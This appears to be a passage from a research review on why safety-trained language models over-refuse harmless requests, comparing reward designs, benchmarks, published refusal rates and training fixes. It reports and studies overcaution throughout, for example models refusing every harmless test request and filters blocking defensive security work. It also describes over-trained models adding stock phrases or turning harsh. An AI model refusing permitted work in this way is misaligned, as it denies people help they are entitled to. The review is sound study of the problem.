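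Their new method replaced the workers' judgements of harm with a language model's. First, a model trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, criticized its answers using one of 16 principles, and rewrote them. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the rewritten one says that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers, which supplied the good examples that the earlier data had lacked. Then a language model compared pairs of responses and picked the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

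They reported that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections to harmful requests. They based this on reading sample responses and gave no refusal rate. The method changed both the example answers and the judge of harm, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The researchers also changed the instructions for the people who compared the finished models, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Under this rule, the harmlessness score of a model trained the old way fell late in training, and the researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive. A harmlessness score therefore depends partly on whether the judges count a flat refusal as a perfect response or a poor one.

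Too much training against the new reward still produced stock responses. Some over-trained models added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to provocative prompts, and others were harsh toward users, but a count of refusals would not measure either fault.

### Three rewards compared

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, measured what the earlier papers had only described. Working at OpenAI, they trained three versions of a language model comparable in size to GPT-4, each with a different reward:

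- **Helpfulness only.** People ranked responses by helpfulness, and the data contained no requests for unsafe content.
- **Human safety data.** The reward model also learned from people's ratings of responses to safety-related prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7. If the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal earned a 7, a long-winded one earned less, and forbidden content earned a 1.
- **Rules.** The researchers added a score based on written rules to the helpfulness reward.

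To apply the rules, a grader model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of a response. One statement is that the response refuses, and another is that it criticizes the user. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are these probabilities, the total reward is

helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The researchers set the weights w by generating four responses to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and fitting w so that better responses would outscore worse ones by at least 1 point. On a harmless request, a refusal ranks below an answer, so the rules penalize wrong refusals as well as harm. This raises the level of risk at which refusing becomes the best response.

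Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Reward | Harmless requests not refused | Unsafe content avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.13% | 93.64% |
| Human safety data | 84.70% | 100% |
| Rules | 97.01% | 97.27% |

The model trained on human safety data refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with about 2% for the model trained only on helpfulness. The rules removed more than half of the unsafe content and raised the refusal rate to only 3%.

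The choice between the two safer models depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse an unsafe response is than a wrong refusal. Compared with the model trained using rules, the model trained on human data avoided unsafe content in another 2.7% of cases but wrongly refused in another 12.3%. If these rates hold and half of all requests are harmful, the model trained on human data is better when an unsafe response is at least 4.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, an unsafe response has to be about 450 times as bad.

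The models ranked in the same order in an automated test on 1,338 other prompts. They refused 2.2%, 15.6% and 5.1% of harmless requests and produced unsafe content at rates of 13%, 1% and 6%. This test had a much larger sample than the human evaluation, in which the difference between 97.27% and 100% is about ten responses at most. However, the automated grader used the same kinds of statements as the rules, so it could miss the same errors.

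Unlike the third model, the two safer models had imitated example responses to safety-related prompts before reinforcement learning. When Mu and colleagues tested a smaller model, they found that using the rules without these examples made it refuse more harmless requests, while using the examples alone improved its safety only moderately. The figures in the table therefore reflect the combined effect of each reward and its examples.

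### The model that refused everything

The 15% refusal rate came from the researchers' second attempt. Their first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the test set and got a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced this over-refusal to the comparison data. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt, but had not specified how many harmless prompts needed a low-rated refusal. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts included one, and overall, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusing a harmless request almost as high as answering it helpfully, so even a small expected penalty for answering could make refusal the higher-scoring choice.

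The problem arose even though safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. To fix it, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 refusals. The data had lacked examples of bad refusals to harmless requests, which made refusing look better than it was, just as the lack of good responses to harmful requests had done in the 2022 data.

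The researchers also varied the rule-based method, using a smaller model:

- **Grader size.** The smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%. Larger graders led to fewer wrong refusals, while safety stayed about the same. With small graders, training seemed mainly to encourage refusing.
- **Prompt mix.** Raising the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests.
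- **Weights.** In place of fitted weights, the researchers tried fixed scores from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplied them by ten. Fixed scores generally led to more wrong refusals than fitted ones. But the tenfold version was about as safe as the model trained on human data and refused far fewer harmless requests.

The results for grader size and prompt mix fit the theory that false alarms and too many harmful prompts both act like a heavier penalty. The tenfold weights show that a heavy penalty doesn't have to cause as much over-refusal as the human data did. Multiplying all the scores by ten also made the penalty for refusing a harmless request ten times larger.

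Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data also lowered the rate of wrong refusals by 16 percentage points.

### Reward models trained only on harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined the reward model by itself. They trained 54 reward models on comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022, with three runs for each combination of six small language models and three datasets (helpfulness, harmlessness or both).

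One of their tests used harmless and harmful prompts from the XSTest benchmark. Each prompt came with a refusal and an answer, and a reward model was correct if it gave the appropriate one a higher score. The average results were:

| Training data | Correct when refusal was right | Correct when an answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
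| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The models trained only on harmlessness preferred the refusal for about 99% of harmful requests and 94% of harmless ones. Those trained only on helpfulness preferred to comply almost regardless of the request. Tanwar and Atanasova stress that models trained on both did worse on harmlessness than the harmlessness-only models and worse on helpfulness than the helpfulness-only models. But only the mixed models preferred refusals much more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and they still preferred the refusal for 36% of the harmless ones.

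The researchers also switched off the 10% of neurons most active on the harmlessness data. In the models trained only on harmlessness, this lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points where refusing was right and raised it by 27 points where answering was right. We would expect this pattern if those neurons favored refusals in general.

These percentages are not refusal rates, because nobody used the reward models to train a policy. A policy writes its own responses, and some of them may score higher than either of the two in the test. The reward models were also small, and came from the SmolLM2 family and from GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time, and were much less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. A large model trained on the same comparisons might therefore separate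 harmful requests from harmless ones far better.

The comparisons also have the gap that Bai and colleagues described, so a reward model trained on newer data might be less likely to favor flat refusals. But the old data is still in use. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

### How benchmarks measure over-refusal

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, all written by hand. A typical safe prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the unsafe prompts are counterparts to the safe ones, so the test shows whether a model responds to the meaning of a request or only to words like "kill". A model that refuses everything would fail all the safe prompts, even though it would do well on the unsafe ones.

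OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. Its hard set contains about 1,000 of the supposedly harmless prompts, chosen because several models refused them. A model's refusal rate on the hard set therefore doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter refusals.

The measured over-refusal rate can depend heavily on the benchmark. The model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused 4.5% of the safe XSTest prompts they used, but about 15% of the harmless requests in the human evaluation, which combined the same XSTest prompts with real users' requests that an automatic filter had flagged. If the model refused XSTest prompts at about the same rate in both tests, it must have refused roughly 40% of the flagged requests that the judges considered harmless.

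*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found that the small open model Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe XSTest prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. Several models refused much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, and the audit warns against generalizing from either benchmark.

People also disagree about which prompts are harmless. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 volunteers judge a tenth of the prompts from each benchmark, using the hard set for OR-Bench. The volunteers considered about half of the supposedly harmless OR-Bench prompts toxic, but far fewer of the safe XSTest prompts. Nearly all of them objected to an OR-Bench prompt about how to express controversial opinions online without detection. They split evenly over another OR-Bench prompt, about how to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop.

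These judgements have a large effect on measured over-refusal. The volunteers judged that the open model Gemma-2 answered only about a quarter of the OR-Bench prompts, so counting every refusal would put its over-refusal rate at around 75%. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if most volunteers considered the prompt harmless, and got a rate of 32%. That rate is a share of all the prompts, including the toxic ones, and would be roughly twice as high as a share of only the prompts that the volunteers considered harmless.

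The labels in XSTest seem sounder. *CourtGuard* argues that disagreements over them come from ambiguous prompts or overly cautious judges, not from systematic mistakes in the labels. But *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may no longer challenge the best models. Three of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused none of the sampled safe prompts.

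The same model can wrongly refuse far more often when the test prompts change. Zhang and colleagues wrote harmless tasks that contained a toxic phrase, such as counting the words in a sentence about making a bomb. The open model Llama-3.1 wrongly refused 87% of them, compared with 17% of the safe XSTest prompts. The researchers then built a program that searches for harmless prompts that models refuse. Ten models refused an average of 64% of the prompts in the resulting collection. Such prompts help researchers find over-refusal, but they exaggerate how often it happens in ordinary use.

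It can be hard to decide whether a response is a refusal. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three researchers labeled responses to all 450 XSTest prompts and disagreed on about 11% of them. Many of the disputed responses complied in part. A response that explains how locks work but not how to pick them, for example, could count as an answer or a refusal. Such disagreement matters less when comparing models if the judges treat every model alike. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their measurements of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.36.

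### Rates in late 2026

Developers now publish over-refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers requests on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model with no added instructions, as developers can use it, and again with the standing instructions from Anthropic's own chat service. Both tests left out the filters that normally run alongside the models.

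| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, chat instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, chat instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

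These rates are far below the 15% that Mu and colleagues measured in 2024, but the prompts were different, so the gap doesn't show how much training has improved. Models that over-refused more were not always safer. With no added instructions, Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests most often, but Fable 5 handled more of the harmful ones safely.

The chat instructions made each model better at handling harmful requests but also more prone to wrong refusals. For Fable 5.1, the share of harmful requests handled badly fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%, while wrong refusals rose from zero to about one in 300. Training can't explain that change, because the same model was tested with and without the instructions. Measuring over-refusal only through the chat service therefore captures the combined effect of training and instructions.

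The first column comes closer to measuring the effect of training, but it doesn't isolate the harmlessness reward, because a model also learns from ordinary text, example answers and rewards for other tasks before it is released. To find out how many refusals the harmlessness reward causes, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained the same way but without that reward, much as Mu and colleagues did. A low rate of wrong refusals doesn't show that the penalty was small, since even a heavy penalty can cause few of them if the grader is accurate and the reward also penalizes wrong refusals.

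Results also vary with the type of task. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Filters can have a much larger effect than anything in the table. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's test without filters or added instructions,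 Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests. The questions differed, but the size of the gap suggests that the filters caused most of the refusals Vals AI saw.

Some restrictions have little to do with the harms that harmlessness training usually covers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models because it was concerned about speeding up AI development. A researcher who got a poor answer about training a language model could easily mistake the effect of this policy for overcaution learned in training.

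Designers sometimes accept in advance that their safeguards will block some harmless requests. Anthropic writes that it gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and that they will continue to block some harmless uses. These filters block less defensive security work than Fable 5's did, but more than those on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. An accepted block is still a refusal for a security engineer who only wants to patch a known flaw.

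## What causes over-refusal, and which changes in training reduce it?

When a trained model refuses to explain how to stop a frozen computer program, the cause may be its reward or what it learned from that reward. In the first case, the reward after the safety penalty is higher for refusing some harmless requests than for answering them. The best policy under that reward refuses those requests, so over-refusal gets worse as further training brings the model closer to that policy. Adding harmless requests to the training data does not help if the reward scores them the same way.

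According to the generalization explanation, the reward correctly scores a good answer above a refusal. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to refuse "How do I kill my neighbor?" can also make it refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" More training on harmless requests like the second one should then reduce over-refusal without any change to the reward. Lowering the penalty should mostly make the model less safe.

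### How to tell the two apart

Over-refusal can come from the reward or from the way the model learned, and the refusals look the same to a user. To find the cause, developers can take harmless requests that the trained model refuses, write a good answer to each, and score both the answer and the refusal with the reward used in training. Suppose a correct answer to the Python question is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0, and the penalty for a flagged answer is 20. If the grader flags 10% of correct answers because they contain the word "kill", answering scores 1 − 2 = −1 on average, so refusing is the best policy and the reward is the cause. If the grader never flags these answers, answering scores 1, and the refusals come from the way the model learned.

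A second check is to keep training on the refused requests without changing the reward. Refusals should persist or increase if the reward is causing them, and decrease if the model has overgeneralized. The check works only if the model still answers sometimes, because a model that always refuses never receives the higher reward for answering.

Both explanations can be true when the reward comes from a reward model, because the reward model can also generalize too widely. For example, the OpenAI model that refused every harmless request had a faulty reward because its reward model's training data contained too few bad refusals.

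### Over-refusal without a penalty

Over-refusal also appears after supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers and receives no reward or penalty. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The models then refused 21% to 34% of the safe prompts in XSTest. No penalty can have caused this, although a penalty may still cause over-refusal in models trained with one.

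During this training, refusals of harmful prompts rose together with refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Partway through, one model had about a 10% chance of refusing even ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms. Over-refusal would also rise with training if the reward were at fault, so a rise alone doesn't show that it is.

Lu and colleagues explain the spread with an approximation. If training teaches the model to refuse a prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly as

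change in P(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how much a change in the parameters that alters the response to x also alters the response to x′. The researchers measured K for small samples of harmful, alarming but harmless, and ordinary prompts. It was high between the first two groups and stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning, so the training did nothing to separate them.

They then added a stage before the fine-tuning. It used 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, and pushed the model's internal representations of the two groups apart. The fine-tuning that followed was the same as before. For comparison, they also tried putting the safe XSTest prompts straight into the fine-tuning data. The results below are for the OR-Bench prompts and for the average of five sets of harmful prompts:

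| Model and measure | Standard fine-tuning | Safe XSTest prompts added | Separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OR-Bench prompts answered | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safe responses to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench prompts answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
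| Llama-3-8B, safe responses to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The first and last columns used the same refusal examples and fine-tuning method, so the difference must come from how the models represented the prompts beforehand, which supports the generalization explanation. Safety hardly fell, and on the smallest model it rose. The separation stage did reduce general knowledge to some extent. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions dropped from 45% to 39%.

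The middle column fits the generalization explanation less well, because extra harmless examples helped only one of the three models on OR-Bench. But these examples came from XSTest, which has only 250 safe prompts, so they made up little more than 1% of the training data. The models still refused 16% to 26% of XSTest's safe prompts, even though their training data overlapped with the test, so they had not fully learned the examples they were given. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a larger share of harmless examples.

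### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

A harmful prompt usually contains a lot of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Training a model to refuse this prompt can teach it to associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video" as well as with the deception. The researchers call such wording a refusal trigger.

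To find the triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful prompt in their training data to remove only the harmful intent. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. They also produced looser versions in three steps. The loosest version of the filing cabinet prompt asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

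The main test used a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered so that it refused very little. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned it with a weight of 0.2 on refusing harmful prompts and 0.8 on answering harmless ones, after which it refused 71% of them. It refused 64% of the second-loosest versions and 45% of the loosest. The less a harmless prompt resembled the harmful prompts in the training data, the less often the model refused it, as the generalization explanation predicts. (With no harmless examples in the training, it refused all of the rewritten prompts, but that is less informative, because such training gives a model no reason to answer anything.)

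The researchers also looked at the internal states of a Llama 2 model after similar training. The ordinary harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers in those states than the ones it answered.

Their remedy was to use the rewritten prompts, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. For the altered Llama 3, supervised fine-tuning gave these results:

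| Measure | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary instructions | With 248 rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database tasks refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful prompts not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A set of 248 harmless examples reduced over-refusal more than a set of 22,000 because it covered the wording that the model had connected with refusing. The balance between refusals and answers is therefore not the only factor. Similarity to the harmful prompts also mattered. When the harmless data came from looser versions of those prompts, refusals of general requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while the share of harmful prompts not refused fell from 8% to about 4%.

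The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the middle column is unusually bad. Lu and colleagues also mixed refusals with about 20,000 ordinary instructions from the same source, but their Llama-3-8B refused about 41% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with nearly all of them in the middle column. The two teams used different versions of the model and different training settings. The rewritten prompts also left plenty of over-refusal. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before safety training, but their figures for the supervised runs show this only once, when a Llama 2 model's refusals of the harmless prompts in the JailbreakBench benchmark fell from 56% to 39%.

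They repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, using a rule-based reward that checked whether responses were harmful. Replacing the ordinary instructions with the rewritten prompts lowered refusals of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, and of the hard OR-Bench prompts from 98% to 57%. Since the main change was in the prompts, this suggests that generalization also matters in reinforcement learning. However, safety declined more, with the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse rising from 8% to 25%.

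That drawback is uncertain because the researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Without such a phrase, a safe response to a harmful prompt counts as a failure, and an evasive response to a harmless prompt counts as an answer.

### Why correct examples may not be enough

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked why a model may still refuse harmless requests when its training data includes correct answers to such requests. They looked at gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's parameters.

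Take one harmless request. Let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer, so a higher m means a stronger tendency to refuse. Let g_R be the gradient for training on the refusal, g_A the gradient for training on the helpful answer, and g_H the average gradient from harmful prompts paired with refusals. A small training step of size η on the harmful prompts changes m by about

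η × (g_R · g_H − g_A · g_H)

where the dot stands for the overlap between two gradients. The harmful prompts therefore push the model toward refusing the harmless request whenever their gradient overlaps more with refusing it than with answering it. Suppose the overlaps are 0.5 and 0.2 and η is 0.01. Each step raises m by 0.003. If the overlaps stayed the same for 1,000 steps, m would rise by 3, and the odds of refusing would be about 20 times as high. Training on the correct answer has to overcome this push.

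Chen and colleagues checked a stricter version of the condition, which also requires the effect to come mainly from the ten directions that dominate the harmful gradients. It held for 70% to 84% of the harmless requests they tested on three models. But the formula's predicted changes in m had a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37 with the measured changes, so the overlap explains only part of what happens. They say they have not shown that the overlap is the sole cause.

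Training on refusals to harmful prompts concentrates the gradients in a few directions, partly because refusals use similar wording and partly because of the prompts themselves. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ten main directions accounted for 78% of the squared size of the gradients when harmful prompts were paired with refusals, 57% when ordinary prompts were paired with the same refusals, and 29% when ordinary prompts were paired with helpful answers.

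The same model also contains information that could help it separate the two kinds of request. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless but alarming ones using the model's internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from 0.86 at layer 13 to 0.68 at layer 29, close to the output.

### One hundred harmless examples

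Chen and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 harmless but alarming prompts with answers. They then compared plain fine-tuning with their own method, GOAL. When GOAL trains on an alarming but harmless prompt, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the ten main harmful directions. It also pushes the representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. A further run kept plain fine-tuning but halved the weight on the harmful prompts. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results were:

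| Training | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Safe responses, JailbreakBench | Safe responses, four other harmful sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 26% | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66% | 90% | 96% | 97.9% |
| Plain, harmful prompts at half weight | 69% | 90% | 86% | 87.8% |
| GOAL | 77% | 95% | 96% | 98.6% |

Plain fine-tuning accounted for about 40 of the 51 percentage points that GOAL gained on OR-Bench. Half of the 100 alarming training prompts came from OR-Bench, though the test used different ones. But the model also improved on two benchmarks that supplied no training examples, answering 92% of prompts on one, up from 76%, and 88% on the other, up from 72%. A small number of well-chosen examples can therefore undo a lot of over-refusal with little loss of safety.

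This doesn't show what caused the over-refusal. Meta had already trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with human feedback, and a faulty reward could have led it to refuse harmless requests. Supervised examples would correct that behavior too, because they train the model directly on the right answers instead of on the old reward.

Halving the weight on harmful prompts is the closest equivalent here to lowering a penalty weight. The share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose by less than 3 percentage points, while the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench fell by 10. On the two benchmarks without training examples, halving the weight did about as well as GOAL, so a lower weight does reduce over-refusal on some benchmarks, but with a much larger loss of safety. The run started from data that already included the 100 harmless examples, and a lower weight might have helped more without them.

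With the other part of GOAL switched off, removing the harmful directions from the gradients let the model answer 72% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Removing ten random directions instead gave 60%, and removing the main directions of ordinary prompts gave 51%, both worse than plain fine-tuning. This is good evidence that removing the harmful directions in particular matters.

The benefit varied between models. Gemma-7B answered 62% of hard OR-Bench prompts before this training, 58% after plain fine-tuning, and 70% after GOAL. The newer Qwen3-8B answered 84% before training and 86% after either method. Some of the prompts that these models still refuse may be harmful, given the doubts about OR-Bench's labels.

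A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless, so three students rated responses to 200 harmless prompts for helpfulness and correctness as well as refusal. They did not know which version of Llama-2-7B-Chat had written each response. They counted 21.5% of responses as refusals after plain fine-tuning and 10% after GOAL. The share of responses that were helpful, correct and not refusals was 66.5% after plain fine-tuning and 76% after GOAL.

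Chen and colleagues also retested Lu and colleagues' separation stage and found a smaller benefit. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered to 73%, compared with 66% for plain fine-tuning, but slightly lowered safety. On Qwen3-8B, it did a little worse than plain fine-tuning on both measures. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they started from chat models instead of base models. Both teams agree that models represent harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones too similarly, but they disagree mainly about how much a separate stage adds once the data includes enough harmless examples.

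### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the reward. Earlier models such as o3 learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this can be: o3 gave full technical details about igniting a firework compound when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, and refused when a blunter version asked for the same information. Safe-completion training instead judges the response, with the reward

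r = h × s

Here s is a safety score between 0 and 1. A response that follows the content policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and milder violations fall in between. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, can be high if the response does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

Suppose someone asks how to open a lock, and the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Full instructions have a helpfulness of 0.9 but count as a moderate violation, with a safety score of 0.5, so their reward is 0.45. A general explanation of how locks work is completely safe and has a helpfulness of 0.6, so its reward is 0.6. A flat refusal is also completely safe, but its helpfulness and reward are only 0.1. The general explanation earns the highest reward, for the same reason that a safe partial answer could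 replace refusal in the earlier calculation.

This reward also reduces the damage from false alarms, because multiplying the scores means a false alarm can lower an answer's reward to zero but not below it. Suppose a grader wrongly gives a safety score of 0 to 5% of full answers to a harmless question. Answering still averages 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, far more than a flat refusal. With a subtracted penalty of 20, the same error rate was enough to cancel the value of answering.

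The weakness is that a dangerous answer can't score below zero either. Suppose it earns 0.9 when the grader misses the danger and zero otherwise. If the grader misses it with probability p, its average score is 0.9p. That beats a flat refusal worth 0.1 whenever p is above 11%, but it beats a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives, worth 0.5, only when p is above 56%. Credit for indirect help therefore makes the model safer as well as more useful, because a helpful refusal still outscores a dangerous answer when the grader misses more of them.

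### How safe-completion training performed

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same, and changed only the safety-training method. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects, with four responses to each. A language model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (possibly harmful, with unclear intent) and malicious. It also graded each response as safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

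Safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly but significantly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. In a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risks, the versions with and without this training were equally safe, and the one with it scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

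The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. GPT-5's safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also less severe. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the new reward contributed.

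People outside the company judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal or dangerous activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Human judgement | Refusal-trained version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled comparison gives stronger evidence that the new training improves refusals than that it prevents needless refusals. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where a refusal was usually right and the new model refused more usefully. The gain was small on benign prompts, which are the ones that matter for over-refusal in the strict sense. However, Yuan and colleagues note that their sorting leaned toward caution, so some prompts labeled malicious may have been legitimate, and part of the large gain could also reflect fewer needless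 refusals.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward either, because the new method also changed the example responses that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. The old examples taught it to comply or refuse, while the new ones also showed it how to give a limited, safe answer. The result fits the reward explanation, but better examples could account for some of it.

The controlled model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

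*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), later work from another group, has the same aim but doesn't test the reward. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, first toward refusing and then toward offering an alternative. On two open models, this produced more constructive responses to harmful requests and largely preserved usefulness on harmless ones. A model can learn to refuse more helpfully from a new reward, but developers can get some of the same effect without retraining it.

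### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often just confirms a decision to refuse instead of working out what an ambiguous request means. On harmful prompts, they gave the reasoning and the final answer separate, competing rewards. On harmless prompts, they used an ordinary reward for helpfulness.

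The researchers first added the reasoning reward to the answer reward and applied the total to the whole output. The final answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning reward kept changing the model, and its answers to harmless prompts then became less helpful. When the researchers left out the outputs whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning reward fell during training, so the model was no longer learning that objective. Training worked as intended only after they applied the reasoning reward to the reasoning and the answer reward to the final answer.

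The drop in helpfulness supports the generalization explanation. The reward for harmless prompts never favored a worse answer, but training on harmful prompts made answers to harmless ones worse because the same parameters produce both. A reward can therefore look sound for each type of prompt and still train the model badly when its parts apply to the wrong words.

Kim and Kumar compared models with a score that combines the share of attacks a model resisted with the share of harmless but alarming prompts it answered. Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for a version that applied both rewards to the whole output and 0.892 for a version that rewarded only the answer. All three used the same data and starting model.

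These differences are modest, and a model can score fairly high while doing badly on one of the two measures. The score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared shares, so a model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still score 0.71. A model with shares of 100% and 85% scores slightly higher than one with 92.5% on both. The score therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals. The tested model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers averaged the parameters of four training runs to get each of the three versions. Whether the method helps larger models is unknown.

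### Changing the data and the reward together

Newer methods often change both the harmless examples and the reward. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a reasoning model to check whether each request is safe. For harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it adds a reward when the reasoning and the answer agree that the model should respond, and another when the answer is correct and helpful. These requests give the model examples of the distinction it has to learn, and the added rewards make a needless refusal score worse than an answer. If a model trained this way refuses less, that alone doesn't show which of the two changes was necessary.

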